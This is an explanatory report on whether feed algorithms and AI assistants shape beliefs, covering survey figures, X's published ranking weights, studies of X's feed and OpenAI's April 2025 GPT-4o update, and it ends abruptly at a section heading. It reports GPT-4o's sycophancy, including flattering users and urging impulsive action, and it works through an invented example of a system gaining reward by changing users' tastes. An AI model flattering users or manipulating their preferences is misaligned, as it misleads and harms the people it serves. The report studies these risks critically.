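# Whether AI-run platforms shape how people communicate, think and solve problems, and whether that could become control

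## What is the concern, and how much of life do these platforms already mediate?

Online platforms are services through which people reach information or one another: social networks, video sites, search engines and, since ChatGPT's public release in 2022, AI assistants. A platform mediates when people read, write or search through it and it affects the result. A social network does this with a feed algorithm, software that selects and orders the posts each user sees, whereas a telephone line carries whatever the caller says. AI assistants, products such as ChatGPT or Claude that answer, write or act on request, also mediate. They run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text.

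About seven in ten Americans think social media companies have too much political power, according to St. Aubin (2026), *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much*. In the same survey, 55% said this of news outlets, so the distrust extends beyond software. *Social Physics* (Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues, 2026) is a manifesto by 22 scientists who study collective behaviour partly with the tools of physics. They write that algorithms "modify exposure and preferences" and warn of "the danger that predictive models become instruments of manipulation". Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, usually unnoticed.

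### Influence is one claim, control another

People often conflate influence with control in public debate, though the two require different evidence. The claim about influence is that platforms already affect how people communicate, form beliefs and look for solutions, which can be true even if the effects are small, accidental or welcome. A spelling checker, for example, influences how people write, and hardly anyone objects. Researchers test for influence by changing what a platform does for some people but not others, then comparing the groups.

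The claim about control is that this influence could grow into a power to steer people reliably towards chosen ends, with little chance for them to notice, refuse or hold anyone to account. Proving this would require showing that somebody chose the end, that the steering works dependably and not only on average in one sample, and that people lack ordinary defences, such as seeing what is going on, moving to another service, or going to a court or regulator. An experiment in which a feed shifts opinions slightly establishes none of this. Experiments that find very little effect on a company's present product do not rule out such a power either, because the company could have the means of steering people and never have used them.

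People's ability to adapt is also a reason to doubt that control would be easy. Kertész and colleagues note that people learn, anticipate one another and change their behaviour when predictions about them become known. They raise this as a difficulty for a science of society, but it is equally a difficulty for anyone trying to control people, because a trick that people learn to spot tends to stop working on them. How much this protects people depends on how likely they are to spot the trick, and they are probably more likely to spot one in an advertisement than in the order of posts in a feed.

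### Three points at which a platform can act

A platform can affect what information reaches a person, how they word things, and how they arrive at an answer. For example, it could do all three for a tenant whose boiler breaks in January.

Someone who opens Instagram to look at a friend's photographs may also see a video, placed there by the feed algorithm, about tenants who stopped paying rent. Most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok say they generally see news while they are there for other reasons, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which draws on a survey of about 97,500 people in 48 countries and territories. What they see depends partly on company decisions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in 2025 that it would increase the volume of news on Facebook. Facebook then returned to growth as a news source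 after an algorithm change made publishers' posts more prominent, the trade publication Press Gazette reported. The Reuters Institute thinks Meta's decision probably raised reported use, which could have happened without people wanting more news.

The tenant then writes to her landlord. She types "I would", and her email program's autocomplete suggests "appreciate it if you could take a look when you have time". She accepts it. The message is more polite and less urgent than the one she would have written alone, which may or may not help her.

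Usage surveys provide the least information about this kind of mediation because they mostly ask where people go online and seldom how they write. They do give some idea of where people talk. In Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans Engage With News Online?* (2026), 56% of US adults said they had privately chatted about or shared news online in the past week, compared with 26% who had posted, shared or commented publicly. A feed algorithm has little influence on a private message, but a writing aid in the phone's keyboard can affect its wording.

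Finally she asks an AI assistant what she can do. It lists three options and she takes the first. A search engine would have given her pages to compare, but the assistant has already done the comparing for her. Handing mental work such as remembering or reasoning to a tool is called cognitive offloading. It has saved her an hour, and she is better off if the list was good, but she can't easily tell whether it left out another option.

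### From editors to assistants

For most of the twentieth century, small staffs of editors and broadcasters chose what went on a front page or into an evening bulletin, and everyone in the audience got the same one. Early social networks let users make much of this choice through the chronological feed, which shows only posts from accounts they follow, newest first.

Then there were too many posts for anyone to read, and platforms began to rank them. Early ranking favoured recent or popular posts. Later systems predicted each post's engagement (measurable activity such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent) and put the posts with the highest predictions first. Ranked feeds also began to include posts from accounts the user didn't follow. Instagram and X modelled such feeds on TikTok's, and Reddit is now rolling out a "For You" feed that mixes posts from a user's own communities with recommendations,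 as Pew Research Center's *What is your civic personality?* describes.

AI assistants changed the product again by composing new text instead of ordering other people's posts, as a ranked feed does. Search engines now place AI summaries above their links, so even people who never open an assistant read composed answers. The companies plan to go further. Pew Research Center's *How Americans followed the 2026 midterm results* (2026) mentions Google's plan to make its search engine a "personal knowledge agent" and an agreement between Apple and more than 20 news organisations to supply current information to Apple's assistant, Siri.

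None of these stages has eliminated the one before. Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 63% of US adults still got news from television at least sometimes in August 2026, although the share who did so often had fallen from 40% in 2020 to 31%.

Long before these platforms existed, newspapers selected what people read and tried to hold their attention for profit, and some of their owners had political aims. When the Reuters Institute asked people in 26 countries and territories who influences the news, respondents in the United States and Australia rated media owners above every other group it asked about, including politicians.

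Personal tailoring is newer. Newspaper readers could discuss the same front page, but two users of one feed may have seen nothing in common. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, heavily personalised answers from AI assistants could reinforce what users already believe and fragment public debate, but could also make complex subjects accessible and bring people a wider range of perspectives.

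Constant measurement is also new, at least in its detail. An editor knew how many copies sold, while a platform records which post made a particular user pause and can adjust the next one accordingly.

Unlike a newspaper, an AI assistant can answer a reader's questions, and 42% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's survey picked follow-up questions as an attraction of getting news from an assistant. But a conversational system can also develop a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy.

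Dependence on a small number of suppliers is less new than it may seem, since many countries had only one or two television channels for decades. But a single supplier now plays a part in a wider range of activities. Google runs a search engine, a video site and an assistant, and one company's model may help the same person word a job application and understand a medical result. If millions of people use the same few models for such tasks, this could lead to homogenisation, a fall in the variety of expressions, ideas or solutions across a group.

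### How many people, and for what

In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February, 49% said they use AI chatbots, the usual survey term for assistants. In 2024, 33% said so in response to a slightly different question. Twenty-four percent use them daily and 4% "almost constantly". ChatGPT is the most widely used, by 44% of adults, followed by Google's Gemini (24%), Microsoft's Copilot (17%) and Meta AI (14%). Respondents reported the following uses.

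| Use of AI chatbots | Share of US adults, February 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Searching for information | 42% |
| Tasks at work | 38% (of employed adults) |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 24% |
| Medical advice | 20% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% |
| Getting news | 13% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Companionship | 4% |

Most of this use is practical, and people tend to think it helps them. Thirty percent of all adults (about six in ten of those who use chatbots) said the tools help their productivity, while 5% said they hurt it. Opinion on creativity was more divided, with 21% saying the tools help and 11% saying they hurt. These figures are self-reported, and later sections compare them with measured performance.

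For news, social media matter far more than assistants. The Reuters Institute found that 54% of respondents across 48 countries and territories use social media and video networks for news, which puts these networks ahead of television (52%) and news organisations' own sites and apps (51%) for the first time. The institute reasonably calls this a drift rather than a shift. The networks took the lead mostly because television has lost 13 percentage points and news sites have lost 12 since 2020, while use of the networks has stayed roughly stable. Reliance on them has still grown, with 30% of respondents now calling them their main source of news, up from 22% five years ago, and 12% using no other source, double the share in 2020.

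The American figures look similar. Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 59% of US adults get news from social media at least sometimes. Facebook and YouTube are well ahead of other platforms, with 40% and 34% of adults regularly getting news there. The shift has been fastest among young adults. According to *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (Matsa, 2026), 39% of adults under 30 regularly get news on TikTok, up from 9% in 2020.

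Assistants are still a minor source of news. Ten percent of the Reuters Institute's respondents use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and the institute found no increase in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. Small differences between such figures deserve little weight, because the wording of the question strongly affects the answers. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that in August 2025, 9% of US adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes and another 16% did so rarely, for a total of 25%. Six months later, only 13% told Pew that they use chatbots to get news. Use probably didn't halve while chatbots in general were spreading. More likely, people who rarely get news from chatbots answer no to a yes-or-no question.

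The figure for politics is even lower. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Most of these users wanted facts about candidates or checks on claims, and fewer asked for suggestions about how to vote.

The figures for chatbots leave out AI summaries in search results. Pew Research Center found in February that 60% of US adults say they read these summaries, and another 10% are unsure whether they do. Search pages may be where many people see the most AI-written text, whether or not they think of it as AI. But people don't necessarily trust what they use. Only 20% of the Reuters Institute's respondents trust answers from chatbots and 22% trust news on social media, compared with 37% who trust news overall. Of those who get news from chatbots,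 42% say they always or often click through to the original source, though they may overstate how often they do.

### What would count as evidence of an effect

User counts measure exposure to a platform, but do not show whether it changed anyone's mind. Simple comparisons between users and non-users do not show this either. The Reuters Institute classes 38% of people who get news from chatbots as "news lovers", compared with 22% of all respondents. If chatbot users turned out to know more about politics, the most likely reason would be that they cared more about it to begin with.

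A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Researchers randomly assign people either to a group that gets the treatment being studied or to a control group that doesn't. With enough people, the groups will be similar in age, politics and everything else, so any later difference between them must come from the treatment or from chance. Researchers can then use statistics to estimate how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference at least that large.

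In a hypothetical experiment, researchers give 1,000 people a ranked feed and 1,000 others, the control group, a chronological one. After six weeks, they ask everyone how much they agree with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The control group averages 50 and the ranked-feed group averages 52. The attitude shift, which is the difference in stated agreement from the control group, is 2 points.

The significance of a 2-point shift depends on how much people's answers already vary. The standard deviation measures this variation, and is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the group's average. If it is 20 points here, the shift is a tenth of a standard deviation. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the control group to above about 54% of it. The change is barely noticeable in one person, but it could matter across an electorate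 if it lasted and affected votes as well as survey answers.

The same change in a percentage can look small or large depending on how it is reported. When the share of people who get news from chatbots goes from 7% to 10%, it is correct to report a rise of three percentage points (10 minus 7) or of more than 40% (3 divided by 7).

A finding of "no effect" usually means that any effect was too small for that experiment to detect, and a study of 200 people can miss quite large ones. Even a very large experiment can miss effects on society as a whole, because people in the control group still talk to friends who use ranked feeds and still read newspapers whose editors watch what spreads there. If platforms have changed public life for everybody, both groups are affected, so comparing them will not show the change.

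## How do platforms choose what to show or say, and can that steer people unintentionally?

What a platform shows or says depends on scores. A feed algorithm ranks posts by score. A company that trains an assistant scores its answers, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score stands in for something much harder to measure, such as whether people are later glad they read the post or took the advice. When the score is a poor measure of that, the platform can push people in a direction that nobody at the company chose.

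### From millions of posts to 35

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind "For You", its default feed. The documentation that X (2026) released in May describes what happens when a user opens the app.

The system loads the user's recent activity (such as likes, replies and shares) and the accounts they follow. Then it gathers posts it might show. Some are recent posts from followed accounts. Others come from a search across the whole network, which represents the user and each post as lists of numbers and looks for posts whose numbers match the user's. Suppose each list had just two numbers, one for football and one for cooking. A user at (0.9, 0.1) and a post at (0.8, 0.2) would have a match score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while a recipe at (0.1, 0.9) would score only 0.18. Real lists are much longer (256 numbers in the small demonstration model that X gives away),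 and their numbers aren't labelled by topic.

Before scoring posts, the system removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from accounts they have blocked and posts with words they have muted.

The remaining candidates go to a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies LLMs. For each post, it estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, report it or block its author, among other actions. It is trained on records of what users did with earlier posts, so if similar users replied to similar posts 4 times in 100, its estimate for a reply should be near 0.04. X's May documentation lists 15 such actions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the fuller code that X released in August 2026, counts about sixty predictions, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

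The system then combines these predictions into one score. It multiplies the probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

In an invented example with only two actions, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10.

| | Like (weight 1) | Reply (weight 10) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post A | probability 0.10, adds 0.10 | probability 0.01, adds 0.10 | 0.20 |
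| Post B | probability 0.04, adds 0.04 | probability 0.04, adds 0.40 | 0.44 |

Post B wins, though users are less than half as likely to like it. With these probabilities, B ranks first only if a reply counts for more than two likes. The order therefore depends on a weight that people at the company still set, even though X stresses in its documentation that it has removed its hand-written rules about what is relevant and now leaves that to the network.

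According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the system then lowers the scores of repeat posts by the same author so that one busy account can't fill the feed. The second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, with a floor of 25% for later ones. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. The system can also lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place to help it find readers. It then selects 50 posts, checks them for spam, violence and the like, and shows 35. These checks are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so a post can reach its author's followers and almost nobody else. Finally, the software may reorder posts to keep advertisements next to suitable ones.

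Whatever the user does next becomes part of the history that the system loads the next time. This is why people see more woodworking videos after watching them for a few days. It also means that the system gets evidence only about posts it has shown. If it never shows someone poetry, their record will contain no sign that they like it, and the estimate of their interest will stay low. The slot for little-seen posts partly remedies this.

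### The weights X has published

In 2023, when Twitter first released some of its code, researchers found a formula for ranking tweets in an accompanying file. A like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, so one reply counted as much as 54 likes. The release left out many other parameters. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University warned at the time that platforms change such weights often, and said Twitter had already updated the file once.

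In January 2026, Musk, who owns X, promised to publish the code again and then every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). According to Antipov's Russian-language report, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), the 13 August release was the first that year to include the weights in use. Some of those weights are listed below.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Copying a link to the post | 20 |
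| Replying | 5 |
| Quoting the post | 5 |
| Sending it in a private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Clicking "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

People soon divided the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5) and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X added a note to the code to correct this. Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting the post, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. According to Antipov, X explained that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If so, the report term typically subtracts less than half of what the like term adds, despite its larger weight.

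A reply has ten times the weight of a like here, the same ratio as in the invented example. With X's numbers, post A scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.22. That gap is small compared with the penalty for clicking "not interested". If users were just 0.3 percentage points more likely to click that button on B than on A, A would score higher. Heavy penalties can therefore hold back posts that annoy people. The Knight Institute welcomed the heavy penalties in the 2023 formula because they let users train the feed to avoid what they don't want. But the penalties apply only when people use the button. Someone who writes a furious reply instead raises their estimated chance of replying to the next such post.

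The most recent reading of the code is *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who goes through each release with an AI assistant. It covers changes up to late 2026, when a like was worth 0.708 and "not interested" −55.72. The penalty for "not interested" has fallen from about 86 times the weight of a like in August to about 79 times. These ratios matter, rather than the raw weights, because multiplying every weight by the same number would leave the order of posts unchanged. Mick describes the penalty as growing, which is true compared with the previous week.

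X also announced in October that it was changing what its algorithm predicts. Musk described one model that estimates viewing time more accurately and another that finds posts people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presented this as a move away from likes, reposts and replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* is more cautious. It points out that X hasn't disclosed how much influence the new models have or whether all users have them, and that a heated argument can hold a reader's attention as well as a useful explanation can. Viewing time does have one advantage over replies, because it also covers the many people who read and never respond.

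Outsiders can verify only part of how X ranks posts. Before the August release, outside researchers trained and ran X's scoring system themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). X kept back the systems that use Grok, the LLM from Musk's AI company xAI, to predict whether a post breaks its rules. X says spammers would exploit them, Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. After an earlier release, the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubted in *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that partial code would bring much clarity, partly because Grok's role in the ranking was unclear. The August release addresses some of that concern, but it comes with synthetic data in place of users' real histories, so outsiders can check the formula more easily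 than which posts get a high score for real people.

### What happens when people reply because they are angry

The formula doesn't mention anger, but Ziv Epstein, a researcher at Stanford, and his co-authors studied whether the feed favours it anyway. Engadget describes their work in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. They recruited 715 American users of X, who completed a questionnaire about their values and installed a browser extension that collected posts from both their ranked feed and their feed of followed accounts. Posts from followed accounts tended to reflect users' stated values. 404 Media, citing the paper, reports that the posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values.

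Epstein attributes this to how heavily X weights replies. They make up less than 7% of interactions but count for much more than likes. People reply to posts that outrage them, and the system then finds more posts of that kind. The pattern was stronger for Democrats. The researchers are not sure why, but X may have more right-wing posts, or Democrats may reply more often to posts they disagree with.

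The study didn't randomly change anyone's weights, so it can't prove that replies were the cause. The best support for that comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger), and that X knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. He had little to gain by admitting this. He also claimed that a change made the previous month had greatly reduced the problem. That claim deserves more caution, because he made it in defence of the product and Engadget's reporter saw no improvement in his own feed.

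The change raises the weight on a predicted reply to an original post from 5 to 20 when two people follow each other. Bier called this a 15-fold boost, but according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code adds 15 to the usual 5, a fourfold increase. The system still can't distinguish friendly replies from angry ones. The change helps friends' posts compete with strangers' posts, on the reasonable guess that people are mostly civil to their friends.

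X has since tried another fix. It now labels posts that seem to fish for replies and, according to its description of the label, doesn't count predicted replies to those posts in the ranking. Mick thinks this is already in effect but couldn't confirm it because one of the switches isn't in the public code.

A feed that doesn't match people's values isn't necessarily harmful. Many critics of social media worry that people see only views they share, and a feed full of opposing posts has the opposite problem. It could broaden people's minds, but that probably depends on which opposing posts it selects, and the ones that draw the most replies are unlikely to be the most thoughtful.

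Mistakes can also steer people. In July 2026, X fixed a fault in its recommendations that may have filled users' main feeds with posts from accounts they don't follow, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026).

### How a company shapes an assistant's answers

An assistant composes each answer a word or part of a word at a time, and its company influences those choices at several stages.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge quantity of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has no consistent way of responding. It may answer a question or follow it with five more, because its training text also includes lists of questions.

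The company then trains the base model to behave like an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model first learns from examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes responses to a prompt, the company's system rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings combine several reward signals: whether an answer is correct, whether it is helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI writes that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

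This is close to X's weighted sum, except that X applies its weights each time someone opens the app, while OpenAI applies its weights during training, and their effects remain in the model. OpenAI also gives no figures for its weights.

System prompts and memory also influence a model's answers after training. A system prompt is text the company places before a conversation, usually hidden from the user, with instructions about tone, tools or forbidden subjects. The company can rewrite it within hours. Memory carries details from a user's earlier conversations into new ones. This saves people from explaining their circumstances every time, but it can also mean that two people who ask the same question get different answers without knowing it.

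Human ratings are useful because most people can tell which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write a complete rule for a good answer. The ratings are less reliable when users ask about an unfamiliar subject, because they can judge whether an answer is clear and friendly much more easily than whether it is right.

For example, suppose a user shows an assistant a business plan with a serious flaw, and the assistant can either point out the flaw or praise the plan. In this invented case, a grader that checks accuracy gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.6, while users' approval is 0.5 for the frank answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If approval counts for a fifth as much as the grader's score, the frank answer has the higher total, 0.90 to 0.78. If both count equally, the flattering answer does, 1.5 to 1.3. A change in weights can therefore produce sycophancy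 even if every signal is sensible and nobody wants a flattering assistant.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one such case. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter people. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which worried OpenAI more than the flattery because it could affect their mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

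The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

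OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The automated tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users, who liked it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback used in training, so it was poorly suited to catching a fault in that feedback. A few of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the positive test and trial results, released the update, and later said that releasing it was the wrong decision.

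The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good.

This account comes from OpenAI, which called its explanation of the causes an early assessment. No outsider could rerun the training without the thumbs signal to measure its effect. But the account is broadly credible, because in it OpenAI admits that it misjudged the situation and overrode a warning.

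The episode is also some evidence that companies can't easily steer people in this way, since users and journalists noticed within days and OpenAI rolled back the update. But people noticed because the flattery was blatant. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it. A model that agreed with its users only a little too often could have passed the same tests and might have drawn no complaints.

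### Why a system could gain by changing the user

What people read and hear can change what they want. If a system earns rewards over a long period, it may earn more by making users easier to please than by satisfying the tastes they already have.

In an invented example, a system runs for ten periods, which could be weeks. It can serve a person's present tastes and earn 0.5 in each period. Or it can spend the first two periods showing material the person doesn't much like yet, which earns only 0.2 each time but shifts their tastes, and then earn 0.8 in each of the other eight.

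| | Periods 1–2 | Periods 3–10 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serve present tastes | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 8 × 0.5 = 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Change the tastes first | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 | 6.8 |

A short-sighted system counts only the reward for its next choice, so it compares 0.5 with 0.2 and serves present tastes every time. A far-sighted system compares the totals over all ten periods, 5.0 and 6.8, and changes the person. In this example the two paths tie after four periods, so changing the person gives a higher total only if the system counts rewards over more than four. Most far-sighted systems also give later rewards less weight than immediate ones. If each period counted for less than about 72% of the one before, serving present tastes would give the higher total here even over all ten periods.

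The system tries different sequences of content, and training makes the ones that bring in more reward more likely. If the most rewarding sequences happen to work by altering people, the system will alter people, even if it has no concept of persuasion and no ill will.

Changing someone's tastes can be a good thing. A music teacher who makes a pupil sit through two dull weeks of scales is following the second path, and the pupil may be grateful for the rest of her life. But the total would be 6.8 whether the person had come to love chamber music or had become easier to enrage. The total also scores the later periods by the person's new tastes. If their original tastes would have given the later material 0.2 each time as well, the second path is worth only 2.0 by those tastes, and it is not obvious which tastes should count.

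A short-sighted system, like those in the cases above, can shift someone's tastes as a side effect. It shows a post because the person is likely to reply to it today, the post makes them a little angrier, and tomorrow they are more likely to reply to something similar. Nothing in the system's reward favours that drift. A far-sighted system's reward does favour it, so the system would keep searching for ways to produce it, even if a repair blocked one of them.

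As published, X's ranking looks short-sighted. Its score covers only what one viewer will do with one post, not how that viewer will behave next month. The nearest exception is the weight on following the author, since a follow affects later feeds. The training OpenAI describes is also short-sighted, because the model writes a response and is rated on that response. In its first statement, the company blamed the sycophancy on this. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about LLMs, quotes its admission that "we focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

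The obvious remedy is to reward the model for how things turn out over weeks or months, but this helps only if the company measures something that benefits people. Flattery would score badly if the measure were whether people's decisions worked out, but measuring how often they came back would give the model a long-term objective that it could meet by making them more dependent on it.

Companies can also introduce the far-sighted incentive by accident when they choose between versions of a feed. Suppose a company builds two short-sighted feeds, one of which happens to shift people's tastes as in the example. If it tests both for three weeks, the ordinary feed wins by 1.5 to 1.2. If it tests them for ten weeks, the other feed wins by 6.8 to 5.0 and the company keeps it, perhaps without knowing why it did better. X does watch this kind of number. When Musk announced the October changes, he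 also posted a chart of rising time spent on the platform, though IBTimes UK found no independent check of the figures and nothing to show that the ranking changes caused the rise.

Practical obstacles make it doubtful that systems often discover the second path. The gain arrives late and is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that happens to a person in the meantime, such as a new job or an election. A system that abandons unpopular material after one bad period will never reach the third period. However, large platforms have data on hundreds of millions of people, which makes weak and delayed patterns easier to find.

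Simulations can settle only part of this question. A programmer can create artificial users whose tastes change by a known rule and check whether a far-sighted system learns to exploit that rule, but this does not show that real tastes change as easily as the programmer assumed. To show that a deployed system exploits changes in taste, researchers would need to find that its reward covers a long period, that its users change, and that it selects material because of the change. The most direct test would be to run it beside a version with only immediate rewards and compare their choices, which would require the company's cooperation.

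Neither X's published code nor OpenAI's account of GPT-4o describes a system that did this. An experiment with nearly 5,000 X users provides evidence for the second condition. Turning on the ranked feed appeared to make people's political opinions more conservative, and the effect persisted after they went back to a chronological feed, according to Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026). But a short-sighted system could have had that effect without gaining anything from it.

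## Do feed algorithms change what people believe?

Feed algorithms can change what people believe, at least on X. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that turning on the ranked feed made users' opinions on several political questions more conservative within weeks. The shifts were modest, and large experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found none. Whether researchers switch an algorithm on or off probably explains much of the disagreement.

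### Two experiments in one

In 2023, X let people choose between a ranked feed called "For you" and a chronological feed called "Following", so Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without the company's help. Through the polling firm YouGov, they recruited Americans who said they used X at least several times a month. They asked which feed each person already used, then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to use it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the surveys before and after.

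The study was two experiments, one for each starting feed, and in each some people had to switch feeds while others stayed. Of the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the ranked feed and 626 stayed. Of the 3,759 who began on the ranked feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed. Their answers at the end were as follows.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithm | Switched algorithm off |
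| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republican policy priorities (average score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Use X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

The first two columns show the effect of switching the algorithm on. People who switched it on gave 4.7 points more priority to issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. (These are the paper's figures, which differ slightly from the table because of rounding.) An index combining all the questions about policy and current events rose by 0.12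 standard deviations.

The last two columns show the effect of switching the algorithm off, and the differences there could easily be due to chance. This comparison included three times as many people, so it would almost certainly have detected a reversal of the same size.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other). So the algorithm seems to have changed some people's views on the news but not their party loyalties.

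The second and third columns are also very similar. After seven weeks, people who had newly switched to the algorithm gave about the same answers as people who had used it all along. This would make sense if the algorithm changes people's views fairly quickly and then has little further effect. But the researchers didn't randomly choose who was using which feed before the study, so the match could be a coincidence.

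### What the algorithm promoted

Several hundred participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The researchers used an LLM to label the posts and the accounts that posted them, and checked its labels against human judgements.

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed | Estimated relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
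| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% | +19.9% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% | +3.1% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +27.4% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | −58.1% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +21.5% |

Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one in the ranked feed, partly because the sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The ranked feed was conservative only relative to what the same people would have seen from accounts they followed. The mix of sources changed more than the political balance. News organisations lost more than half their share of the feed, while activists and entertainers gained.

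The change in who the posts came from may matter more than the change in their political tilt. In Democrats' feeds, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3%, but Democrats' opinions hardly changed. In Republicans' and Independents' feeds, it rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%, yet these users appear to account for most of the shift in opinion. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that they were more open to conservative messages to begin with. The algorithm also showed each side more posts from its own activists, so a Republican could have seen a similar amount of conservative material, but with more of it from activists and less from reporters.

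Other researchers have found a similar tilt at other times. Gauthier and colleagues cite work showing that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content, years before Elon Musk bought the company. The study Ziv Epstein co-wrote used data from 715 users' feeds in September and October 2024. NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs* reports that the ranked feed favoured posts about order, tradition and following rules over posts about caring for others or protecting the environment. Conservatives tend to put more emphasis on order, tradition and rules, though these are not party positions.

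### Why the effect outlasted the feed

A ranked feed shows people accounts they don't yet follow. If they follow one, its posts will also appear in their chronological feed, so the algorithm can still affect what they read after they turn it off.

Gauthier and colleagues could check this for 2,387 participants who let them see which accounts they followed. Switching the algorithm on made people 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account, from a baseline of 8.0%. Conservative activists in particular gained followers, while liberal activists did not, even though the algorithm promoted them too. By the end, people who had switched the algorithm on had about 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had used the chronological feed throughout. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people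 followed.

I don't think this can be the whole explanation, however.

Only about one in ten long-term users of the ranked feed followed a conservative account, so new follows can't explain everyone whose opinions stayed the same. People who have formed a low opinion of Zelensky may also simply keep it when the posts stop. Gauthier and colleagues claim only that the new follows help explain why opinions persisted.

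### Why removing the algorithm on Facebook changed nothing

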